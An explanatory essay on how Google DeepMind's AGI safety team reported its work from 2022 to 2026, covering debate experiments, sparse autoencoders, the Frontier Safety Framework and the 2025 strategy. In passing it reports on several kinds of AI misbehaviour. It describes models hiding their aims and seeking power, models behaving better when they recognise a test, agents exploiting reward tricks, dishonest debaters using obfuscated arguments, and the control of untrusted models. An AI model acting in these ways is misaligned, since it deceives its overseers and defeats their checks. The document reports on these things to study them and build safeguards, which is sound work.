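# Public summaries by AI lab safety teams: Google DeepMind's 2024 post and its counterparts

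## The team, its earlier updates, and the documents in which labs report safety work

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* summarises the research that Google DeepMind's main group working on existential risk from AI published in 2023 and the first part of 2024. It explains the reasons for each line of work and often assesses how it turned out. Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Anca Dragan posted it on 20 August 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a public discussion site for AI alignment researchers whose posts also appear on the larger site LessWrong. They wrote for that readership, and hoped that other researchers would build on the work and see how their own fitted with it. In October they published nearly the same text for a wider audience, without the address to the forum's community and the closing thanks to its readers.

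Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the company, added in the abstract of a talk at Tufts University, *Paradigms of AI alignment*, that the system should not knowingly act against people's interests. A system that does something it understands its operators would forbid is therefore misaligned, while a chatbot that gets a date wrong has only made a mistake. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of damage from which humanity could never recover. The fear connecting these terms is that somebody will build AGI, fail to align it, and be unable to correct the failure.

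Companies that build the most capable models, usually called labs, employ safety teams to work on such problems. The teams devise training methods, test models for dangerous abilities and study what goes on inside them. At Google DeepMind in 2024, three teams in an organisation led by Dragan shared this work. The AGI Safety and Alignment team focused on the longer term, Gemini Safety handled safety training for the company's current Gemini models, and a third team worked on alignment among people with differing values. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, recorded in December 2025, Shah called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in what happens technically to make AI safe. He leads one, so he has a stake in that judgement. But if he is even roughly right, outsiders have good reason to want to know what these teams do, and they depend heavily on the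 teams themselves for that information.

### What the team had told outsiders before

The August 2024 post describes how the team had changed "since our last post". In Longterm Wiki's copy of the October version, those words link to a hiring notice from May 2022. The team was therefore describing changes since that notice, 27 months earlier, rather than since either of two more recent accounts of its thinking.

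The hiring notice was for two teams at DeepMind, as the company was called before it merged with Google Brain in 2023. The Alignment team looked for ways to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects at once and used conceptual arguments to judge whether a technique might work on much stronger systems. This approach was quick but, according to the notice, gave less useful feedback from reality. The Scalable Alignment team tried the most promising approaches on the strongest models available.

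Its plan had three parts, and the team explained in the notice why it needed all of them. People supervising an AI need help, for example from debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. But an AI can offer a good argument that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer, so the team also wanted explanations that matched the system's real reasoning. That reasoning might run to terabytes, more than anyone could read without help. Even a well-supervised system with accurate explanations might fail in rare situations, so the third part was red teaming, which means deliberately searching for those failures. Red teaming needs the other two parts because without them nobody can tell what counts as a failure.

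A researcher on the Alignment team could start any project after persuading a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives, and persuading enough colleagues to join. Each project needed a written "theory of change" explaining how its result would make a catastrophe less likely. DeepMind described the team as a collection of people with very different agendas. This freedom was attractive to applicants, but it also meant that the team might not have had an overall plan to give outsiders who asked for one.

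A few months later, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collected eight team members' reactions to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 43 arguments that AGI will probably destroy humanity. The eight gave their opinions anonymously and spoke only for themselves. They broadly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system on a good objective does not ensure that it adopts that objective. Most rejected the claim that survival requires a "pivotal act", a single decisive move by a small group to stop everyone else from building dangerous AGI. They disagreed about whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI, and whether a powerful system's plans could be simple enough for people to check.

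The team itself pointed out that respondents often accepted an argument as stated but doubted that it mattered much, and that a single scale from agree to disagree could not separate the two judgements. Some respondents had also rated short summaries instead of the original arguments. The tables are therefore a poor measure of how worried the eight were, though they are better evidence of where the team's members disagreed. The post also drew practical conclusions, including more work on mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

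One argument the eight rejected was that nobody has a plan. They replied that survival did not seem to require the kind of plan they thought Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and around the beginning of December 2022 his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up a public demand on his behalf in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. OpenAI had published its approach to alignment research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, thought the approach was bad but praised the company for stating it. They challenged DeepMind and Anthropic to do the same, with sensitive parts obscured if necessary. They argued that a written plan puts a project's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or that new evidence has refuted one.

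Yudkowsky had the impression that the two companies had no plan at all. Soares guessed that individuals had plans, or pieces of plans, that their organisation had never agreed on. The hiring notice fits Soares's guess better. So does Shah's remark on the forum in this period that particular people on DeepMind's safety teams had agendas, but there was no "unified agenda". A commenter on the challenge suspected that OpenAI's plan was endorsed only by its alignment team, not by the company's leadership.

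### The slides of March 2023

Three months after the challenge, Krakovna and Shah posted "DeepMind alignment team's strategy", the slides of a talk Krakovna had given to trainee alignment researchers.

According to the slides, the main danger comes from two faults in training. In specification gaming, a system scores well on its training objective in a way that its designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits the situations it met in training, then pursues it in new situations where it no longer matches what anyone wanted. The team thought disaster was most likely to come from training on human ratings, which tends to make models more goal-directed. During this training, a system might acquire its own aims, seek power to further them, and hide this from its overseers. The team wanted to catch this process early and steer it, using "components", which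 are methods for building an aligned system, and "enablers", which are tools such as interpretability and capability tests that show when something is going wrong. Comparing this approach with OpenAI's plan, Krakovna and Shah said they had less confidence that the components would work by default, relied more on the enablers, and put less emphasis on using AI for alignment research.

This gave outsiders a good deal of information, but some readers mistook it for a complete plan. One was glad that the team was making a plan and sharing it. Another thought the plan was pretty good but vague in places, because "mitigating goal misgeneralization" names a problem without giving a method for solving it. The same reader asked for public plans from Anthropic, Google Brain, Meta and Adept. The mistake is understandable, since people were looking for a complete plan after the challenge of the previous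 December.

Krakovna and Shah changed the title to "Some high-level thoughts on the DeepMind alignment team's strategy" and put an explanation at the top. They wrote that the old title had been "poorly chosen" and that some readers seemed to have understood the slides as everything the team had thought, or wanted to say, about an alignment plan. They had meant only to share an outline, "in the interest of partial communication rather than no communication". According to a disclaimer, the slides gave the alignment team's views without DeepMind's official endorsement and were not a detailed or complete plan.

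Another misunderstanding concerned a slide of "general hopes". One hope was that the team's techniques would not have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because they would take effect before training produced one. A critic read the hopes as assumptions the plan depended on, and doubted that all of them would come true. A team member, replying in a personal capacity, said that most were plainly true statements meant to answer people who think alignment is hopeless. For instance, "Interpretability is hard but not impossible" was a reply to the claim that alignment is impossible. After several long comments, the two had cleared up the misunderstanding and disagreed only about how useful and how achievable each item was.

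Sharing the slides was surely better than sharing nothing, because readers could learn from them which dangers the team took most seriously and could criticise what they read. But a new title could not fix the outline's main weakness. When a step was missing, nobody outside the company could tell whether the team had left it off the slides or had not thought of it.

### Five kinds of document

In 2023, readers wanted a strategy paper but received slides from a talk. Labs publish several kinds of safety documents, and it helps to know who is responsible for each one and what they are responsible for.

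A team summary, such as the August 2024 post, is a safety team's periodic account of what it did, why, and what resulted. The team is responsible for the summary, which is written mostly in the past tense. A reader can ask whether the work happened and whether the team judged it fairly, but cannot learn from the summary what the company is required to do with its next model.

A strategy paper makes a case for which future risks matter and what research would reduce them. Its reasoning can be bad even if every experiment it cites is sound. Google DeepMind published one in April 2025, and Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommended it in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as the best statement of the team's "overarching vision". Google DeepMind (2025) also presented its approach to AGI safety on the company's blog, which gave it corporate backing that the 2023 slides lacked.

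A company, rather than its researchers, is responsible for a safety framework, which is a policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions should follow. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes the company's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, as "a set of protocols" for staying ahead of severe risks. The obvious test of such a policy is whether the company acts on it when a model reaches one of the levels set out in it. People disagree about how firmly a framework should bind a company. When Wiblin suggested that Shah was unenthusiastic about firm safety commitments made under public or political pressure, Shah agreed, though he first wanted to be clear about what counts as a commitment.

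A model card gives one model's test results and limits, and the developer is responsible for the accuracy of those results. A risk report uses such evidence to argue for a conclusion about how much danger the company's current models pose, so a reader can accept the evidence and still reject the conclusion. Anthropic publishes documents called risk reports. Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is probably the Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, which Shah and Farquhar cite as an example of the company's risk assessments. Like a model card, it covers one model, but it assesses that model against the company's policy.

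### Questions to put to a team summary

A team summary is the least formal of these documents. No policy fixes its contents, so the authors choose what goes in. Six questions help to judge the result:

1. Who did the work, and how many of them are there?
2. Why did the team choose these priorities?
3. What failed?
4. What does the team plan to do next?
5. What is it withholding?
6. Who outside the company can check the account?

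In August 2024, Google DeepMind reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but gave no base figure. When a reader asked for the team's size, Shah answered that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The two growth rates compound to about 90%, which implies a team of 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. That roughly matches Krakovna's earlier estimate of about 20 to 25 full-time staff on the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams together. The match is only rough because the 2024 team had different boundaries and also ran the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. Still, it suggests that the percentages were accurate and that a few dozen people were doing this work in a very large company.

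Teams should report both their reasons and their failures, because knowing why a project began helps readers judge how it ended. The 2022 job notice explained reasons well, but the closest it came to reporting failures was a remark that the Alignment team had moved away from some earlier research topics over the past year. It didn't say whether those topics had been disappointing. That omission is easier to excuse in a job notice than in a summary of two years' research.

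In 2022 DeepMind listed projects then under way, including a study of "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has mastered its training examples, and an evaluation of feedback on a model's reasoning process. Such plans are useful mainly later, when readers can look for the results, as they could in 2024.

Outsiders can expect at most to learn that a team is withholding some work. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge this in places, writing that most of the team's work on developing safeguards is unpublished and that its recent experiments on debate have yet to appear. Readers then know roughly what the account leaves out, but not whether the unpublished work went well.

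Checking the labs' claims is harder. Anyone can question the authors on the Alignment Forum, and they often reply at length, as Shah did about the size of the team. These replies clear up misunderstandings, but they come from the same people who made the claims. For independent evidence, an outsider needs something to examine directly, such as a released model or a paper detailed enough for others to repeat the work, or an evaluator whom the company has given access.

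## What the August 2024 post reported and how readers answered

By August 2024, the team was more organised than the loose collection of researchers described in the 2022 hiring notice. It was split into AGI Alignment, which had smaller groups for subjects such as interpretability and oversight, and Frontier Safety, which worked on the Frontier Safety Framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities. Dragan and Shah led the team with Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor. Shah's figure of 30 to 50 people excluded colleagues working on present-day safety or on resistance to deliberate attacks. He had calculated the growth rates using one "specific but arbitrary" boundary for who counted as part of the team, and expected other boundaries to give similar rates.

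Outsiders cannot tell from a list of leaders how much power a team has. Shah explained this only in December 2025, when he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the team advises. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he takes it to Dragan, and if she agrees, she recommends to the level above her that the company not launch it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them all. Shah disliked being asked about a veto because he thought the question treated the team and the company as adversaries, and he sees his job as giving decision makers the right information. That may well be a healthier way to run a company, but it also means that nobody can work out from a summary of the team's research what happens when its advice is unwelcome.

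### Three big bets

Shah and colleagues described three "big bets" from the previous year and a half. Amplified oversight, which helps people judge AI outputs they could not judge unaided, would provide the right training signal. Frontier safety would establish whether a model was capable of causing a catastrophe. Mechanistic interpretability might help with both, since reading a model's internal computations is another way to find out its capabilities and goals.

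The Frontier Safety group had led Google's work on the Frontier Safety Framework. One of its main concerns in 2024 was what precautions to take when a model reaches a critical capability level, the point at which it could cause severe harm without them. The group also tested whether models were getting close to these levels. Shah and colleagues described the tests in the group's paper from earlier that year, "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities", as the broadest set anyone had published.

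Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini* (2023) described tests of the first Gemini models in four areas. For cyberattacks, testers gave the models a command line and a series of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The strongest models solved various entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. In studies of persuasion and deception, the models talked one to one with human participants. For self-proliferation, testers built autonomous agents from the models and gave them tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves. The agents were not close to succeeding on most of these tasks. Finally, testers gave the models an incentive to tamper with the computer systems around them, but without hints the models generally failed to identify the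 opportunity.

These results are reassuring about those models, which were soon out of date. They are not conclusive, because they hold for "most" tasks rather than all, and a model that misses an opportunity might take it if given a hint. Shah and colleagues made a stronger claim about the next generation, saying that their tests of Gemini 1.5 were enough to "rule out extreme risk with high confidence". That claim depends partly on how far the test thresholds are below a dangerous level of ability. Shah explained in 2025 that the framework had always relied on a safety buffer. If a test gives warning well before a model becomes dangerous, and abilities grow fairly smoothly, then a recent result for an earlier model can cover the new one. He made an exception for a model's inclination to do harm, which small changes in training could alter sharply.

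In interpretability, the team had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Researchers hope each feature will have a readable meaning. A sparse autoencoder has to use few features while losing little of the original activity when it recombines them. The team designed two new versions, Gated and JumpReLU, that improved this trade-off. It then asked people to interpret features without knowing which version had produced them, and found no loss of readability.

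The team also released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The team chose models small enough for academics to work with but large enough to behave in interesting ways. Gemma Scope may be the most useful item in the summary for outsiders, since anyone can download it and check whether the features mean anything. The team later became much less hopeful that sparse autoencoders would make AI safer.

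Earlier interpretability work had focused on tracing particular behaviours. Researchers learned a good deal about how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, turns an answer it already "knows" into the right letter on a multiple-choice test. They also fixed two faults in a shortcut for identifying which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. The reliable method needs a separate run for every part, whereas the shortcut estimates every part's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass.

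### Debate in theory and in experiments

Most of what Shah and colleagues reported on amplified oversight concerned debate between AI systems. The case for debate began with a theorem about a judge who can do only polynomial-time work, meaning that the effort grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that almost certainly includes problems far beyond what the judge could solve alone.

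Real AI systems do not debate perfectly. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into subproblems that a perfect opponent could answer but a real one could not. The team's "doubly-efficient debate" was a partial solution. It lets an honest debater prove its case with polynomial effort, before an even weaker judge, against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. But the honest debater's effort still depends on the length of an argument that a human could judge, and that argument might be enormous. The team wanted the effort to depend on the length of an argument that an AI could judge, and hoped its work in progress would achieve this.

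Experiments with debate had looked promising. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on reading comprehension, with judges who could not see the text. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. But these judges lacked only information, which debaters could supply by quoting the text. People overseeing a very capable AI would have a worse problem, because they might have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

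*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on 128questions from each of nine datasets, each question with one right and one wrong answer. In three datasets, the questions came with an article that the judge could not see. The other six had no hidden information. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth included images. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge was Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. For comparison, the researchers also had judges answer alone and tested "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, the wrong one half the time, while the judge questions it.

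Judges were generally more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and this is the first result in the paper's abstract. Shah and colleagues left it out of their summary. They reported three disappointments instead:

- When the judge could not see the article, debate did significantly worse than simply giving the judge the article. In theory it should have done about as well, or even better.
- When nothing was hidden, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one.
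- Stronger debaters did little to make judges more accurate. Debate has to improve in this way if it is to work on AI systems much more capable than their judges.

On the second point, the summary was more negative than the paper. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging debaters no stronger than itself, so its result reveals little about overseeing a stronger model. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the benefit was small or absent. A team that wanted to advertise its favourite method could easily have led with the finding that debate beat consultancy, which is a weak baseline because its only adviser often argues for a false answer.

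The researchers found better grounds for continuing in a variation where the strong model argued for the answer it preferred. That answer was correct on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the text questions without them and 71% of the image questions. Under consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the model was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, they accepted its correct answers a little less often but caught far more of its mistakes. This matters for training because a model learns to repeat the mistakes a judge approves.

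Shah and colleagues blamed the judges for the poor results because the debaters' arguments seemed "quite good". Kenton and colleagues had examined 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong, and these only partly support that explanation. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. The other 12 debates, on questions designed to catch common misconceptions, went wrong for more varied reasons, not all of which better judges would have fixed. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and in two debates the honest debater plainly argued badly.

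The paper and the summary both acknowledge a larger limitation in the evidence. Kenton and colleagues only prompted existing models to debate and did not train any to do so, whereas the theory concerns what debaters learn to do when they are rewarded for winning. The team planned to train its judges to behave more like human judges, then train the debaters and see whether the gaps closed.

### Failures that the papers could not report

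The team had also pursued smaller projects. In one, it used the mathematics of cause and effect to study what an agent has an incentive to do, and developed algorithms for detecting which parts of a system behave like an agent. Other projects tested whether a subject deserved longer study. Shah and colleagues openly acknowledged that several of these fell short.

Tracr is a tool that builds small networks to carry out known procedures, so that researchers can check whether their interpretability methods recover them. Fewer people had used it than the team had hoped because its networks are quite unlike trained ones, a risk the team knew about when it started. Another project aimed to explain how a model's early layers store and retrieve facts. It ruled out some simple hypotheses but "didn't reach its ambitious goal".

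A third project aimed to convincingly refute a hope, common in late 2022, that a language model has only a few internal features resembling truth. If that were so, researchers could list them all and find the one that represents what the model believes. The team wanted to show that there are many such features, especially ones that track what other people believe. It did not quite manage to, probably because its model was too weak to have them, but it did find other features that caused several methods for finding a model's knowledge to fail.

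In 2022, DeepMind had listed a study of grokking, a sudden improvement late in training, as under way. The team explained why the improvement comes so late and used the explanation to correctly predict several new phenomena. But it had also hoped that understanding training in this way would make AI safer, and that hope had "mostly not panned out". The team had decided to stop this kind of research.

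Someone who read only the grokking paper would reasonably conclude that the project had gone well and that more would follow. Researchers write a paper when the result is fresh, before they can know whether anyone will use a tool or whether an insight will lead to further work, and they have little reason to announce in it that they are leaving the field. A later summary can report what came of the work and whether the researchers stopped pursuing it, which could save another researcher a year's work. The post's weakness is that Shah and colleagues were summarising published work. All four projects had led to publications, and a project that went too badly for anyone to write up would not have appeared.

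### Collaborations and a plan still to come

Much of the team's work involved people outside the team. Farquhar led a study in *Nature* on predicting a model's false answers from inconsistency in its outputs, and other teams at Google then built on it. Seven team members had supervised trainees in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, and Neel Nanda's trainees alone had produced more than ten papers. The team had also contributed test environments to OpenAI's public set of dangerous capability evaluations. These collaborations gave some outsiders a much closer view of the team's research than any summary could, but not of the company's decisions.

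The team's next step was to revise its whole approach to AGI safety. Shah and colleagues conceded that the three big bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". Even perfect oversight during training might not be enough, since a model could behave differently in situations that training had not covered. The team therefore expected to need other defences, including monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. It hoped to evaluate them using "control", a way of testing whether safeguards would hold even against a model trying to defeat them. Readers had been asking for a plan since 2022, and the post confirmed that the team was still working on one.

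### Questions from readers

The comments on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong were mostly friendly, and some readers pressed for details. One, who was thinking of repeating the debate experiments, asked whether the test questions might have been in the models' training data. The team candidly replied that it had probably not checked in any depth, but that memorised answers could not explain the main result, since no method came close to 100% accuracy. The reader could hardly have learned this from the paper.

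A commenter called bhauth doubted that debate could work at all when the judge lacks the necessary concepts. In bhauth's example, someone has to argue against the inventor of a perpetual motion machine before a boss who has never heard of energy conservation and is impressed when the machine lights a lamp. Shah replied that the boss would not need to understand the whole argument, because the honest side could break its case into smaller claims until the two sides disagreed about something the boss could check, such as the outcome of an experiment. But bhauth thought that inferring a general law from a practical number of experiments already requires the concepts the boss lacks. Shah did not expect the gap between judge and debaters to be so wide, given unlimited time for explanation, and wanted to keep it small by using each generation of AI to help align the next. The exchange ended without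 agreement, and the experiments could not settle the question because their debaters were far from superhuman.

Another reader thought the team's priorities were wrong because it did plenty of basic science, testing and theory but seemingly little "safety practice", such as attacking today's models and training them to resist. The reader cited debate as a warning, since researchers had discussed it for six years before trying it properly, and then it had not worked as expected. A team member answered that Google DeepMind did a lot of practical work, mostly in other teams, but usually did not publish it. This was largely a matter of putting known techniques into operation, which "doesn't really lend itself to paper publications". The team member added that if the AGI team did only this kind of work, its research on future problems might slow down about tenfold.

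The explanation is believable, but it accounts only for the lack of papers, and a forum summary can cover more than papers. Readers would have learned more about the safety of a product they were using from a few paragraphs on which defences protected Gemini, and how well, than from the theory of debate. The team also moved closer to the reader's view of priorities. By December 2025 Shah was telling Wiblin that it increasingly needed people who wanted to "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than write a cool research paper.

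### Should a safety framework contain commitments?

The sharpest disagreement was about the Frontier Safety Framework. A day or so after its release in May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that scores AI companies on safety, criticized it in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). He pointed out that the company often said what it would "aim" to do but never used the word "commit". He also noted that it described five levels of security and four levels of precautions for releasing a model, but didn't tie any of them to particular test results. He thought the plans for testing were reasonable and was glad to see them. He argued that companies should ideally publish both firm promises and looser expectations, and make clear which is which.

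Shah and colleagues accepted in August that the framework had no commitments. They replied that the science was young and best practice would change. What mattered to them was "whether the work is actually done", and they had tested Gemini 1.5. One commenter found this alarming. Under the framework, the company would "formulate a response plan" if a model set off the early warnings, which guaranteed only that it would do something. The commenter asked what would have to happen before it was time for commitments, and argued that until a company could state what would make it stop building such systems, it was asking the public to trust it unconditionally.

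Shah gave a fuller defence in the 2025 interview, speaking for himself and not for Google. He thought it unwise to make commitments, by which he meant promises to act in a certain way in future and not change one's mind, because expert opinion changes quickly. Two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to add writing about alignment to models' training data to make them better at alignment research. By the time of the interview, the prevailing view was closer to the opposite, since such writing might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or to evade the safeguards it describes. On that view, a company that had committed to following the old advice would be making its models more dangerous.

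He also thought that commitments do not bind the companies that make them. Anthropic had used strong language in the first version of its safety policy and then softened it. Shah considered the change an improvement, but it showed that the promises had not held. He thought Google's caution made its statements easier to trust, because it avoided saying it would do things it might not do. In his view, a written rule is too simple to stop clever people who want to get around it, unless it is so strict that it becomes very burdensome to follow.

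*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' policies, supports Shah's claim that companies back out. It reports that some commitments had grown weaker over time without clear justification. But it also raises a problem Shah does not address, which is that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies record their changes and give reasons. Shah's trust in Google's word is also open to challenge. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that 60 British politicians had signed a letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

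Shah's argument is strongest against permanent promises about technical methods. It is much weaker against Stein-Perlman's complaint that precautions were not tied to test results, because a company can publish what it would do today if a model failed a given test and openly revise that plan next year.

Shah and Stein-Perlman disagree less than this suggests. Shah wanted outside experts to examine companies in detail and publish what they found, and his favourite existing scorecard was Stein-Perlman's. If what matters is whether the work is done, someone independent has to be able to check, so Wiblin suggested that companies could at least commit to giving qualified auditors access. Shah thought this was a better kind of promise but still hesitated, because outside evaluators might not keep dangerous information about weapons as secure as Google does. That is a real difficulty, but without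 such a promise, auditors can see only what a company chooses to show them, and the company can change its mind about that too.

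## What had become of the 2024 claims and plans by July 2026

The team published its next summary nearly two years later, in July 2026. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was "fully in the midgame" and was concentrating more on getting its work into Google's products. They arranged the post by research area and did not review the 2024 claims one by one. To learn how those claims held up, readers have to compare the two posts, then consult the team's other papers and what journalists and campaigners found.

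### From sparse autoencoders to simpler tools

By August 2024 the team had made sparse autoencoders more accurate. But nobody knew whether this made them more useful, because there is no list of a model's "true" features to check them against.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team tested whether sparse autoencoders could do something that simpler methods could not. They reasoned that this should already be possible if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model. They chose the task of recognising when a user's prompt has a harmful purpose, even if the user has disguised it. For comparison they used a linear probe, which classifies a prompt by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity. A probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a classifier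 limited to a few readable features from a sparse autoencoder to ignore these patterns, and so to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts, using activity from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new disguises. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous-sounding text.

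The linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a complete separation of harmful from harmless prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not even fit its training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that autoencoders lose information. When the researchers trained a probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

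The autoencoders did help the researchers notice a flaw in their data. In an early version, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could do well by looking for question marks. The linear probe also benefited from correcting this, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues did not think one failure justified a change of direction, since the autoencoders might have learned the concepts badly, or harmful intent might not be a combination of a few clean concepts. Similar results from other groups persuaded them to change course. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, reports that adding autoencoders to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

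By December 2025 the team was more critical of its own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging autoencoders on how accurately they reconstructed activity with few features, without knowing how much a smaller error mattered. The 2024 post had used the same measure to present the new designs as improvements. The team now proposed to start from a problem that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that shows whether a method is making progress, and try the simplest methods first.

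Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers there compared a single pair of prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple comparison.

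One reader, replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, thanked the team for changing course in public because "Most people pivot quietly." Another thought this way of choosing projects would steer people away from important science, since Newton could not have explained in advance what use his mechanics would be. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, argues that judging every method against simpler rivals will favor whatever beats those rivals, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. These objections are good reasons for some researchers to keep pursuing the more ambitious goal, but weaker reasons for this team to have stayed with sparse autoencoders, since it had spent much of 2024 improving a number without knowing what it meant.

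The team has not entirely abandoned autoencoders. It included them in Gemma Scope 2, a new set of tools for outside researchers, and still thinks they are good for discovering things nobody was looking for. But probes, the simple method in the 2025 comparison, ended up helping to protect Gemini from misuse. Shah and Farquhar also believe that the team's change of direction "significantly influenced" interpretability research elsewhere. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an outside survey, offers modest support for this by listing pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda. The label had evidently caught on, but the listing does not show how many people changed what they were working on.

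### Progress on debate, mostly unpublished

Prover-estimator debate, a method the team published after the 2024 post, partly solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. In earlier versions of debate, the opponent had to find a wrong claim among the many difficult ones a dishonest debater made, and might be unable to do so even when it knew the answer was false. In the new version, the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but it can't, because it has made the claims too obscure to judge them itself.

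Shah and Farquhar say this "makes progress" on the problem. They do not say whether it makes honest debating as efficient as the team had hoped in 2024.

Much less is known about the follow-up to the disappointing experiments of 2024. Two years later, the oversight group was spending most of its time on experiments with debate but had not yet published them. They may be unfinished or may have gone badly. The 2026 summary contains nothing like the 2024 post's frank account of bad results.

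The group published a study of people checking facts in AI outputs. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and become less accurate. This complicates any plan to have AI help people supervise AI, because more help can make the supervision worse.

Another project, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to work even when the overseer misses things. An AI agent might learn a trick that takes several steps and earns a reward at the end without anyone noticing. MONA trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, so it gains nothing by preparing a trick for later. The overseer can still reward a step for future benefits they foresee, which allows the agent to carry out long plans.

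### The promised strategy

The team published its promised revised approach in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides severe risks into misuse, where a person gets an AI to do harm; misalignment; mistakes; and structural risks, where people and systems together produce harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented. The paper concentrates on the first two. To prevent misuse, it recommends that developers find out whether a model has dangerous abilities and keep them away from people who would abuse them. To prevent misalignment, it recommends using amplified oversight to train the model well and searching for situations in which the training might fail. In case the training fails anyway, developers should treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. The approach assumes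 that AI will not improve in sudden large jumps, so that the team can test its methods on each generation and correct them in time.

One of the strongest claims of 2024 was that the team's tests of Gemini 1.5 ruled out extreme risk, because the model lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. In the strategy, Shah and colleagues still thought this kind of argument suited the models of early 2025, but warned that it "may stop applying soon". Developers would then have to show that they could catch a model's harmful actions, that its training had given it the right goals, or, though this was still far off, that they understood it well enough to certify it as safe.

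Even sceptical readers welcomed the paper. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in his newsletter Import AI (2025), commended Google DeepMind for being honest about misalignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), praised the company for stating its assumptions. But he called the one about gradual progress "scary as all hell" and wanted a plan in case it proved false. He also expected amplified oversight to break down as AI became more capable, and suggested testing this by asking people who cannot code to judge programming work with an AI's help.

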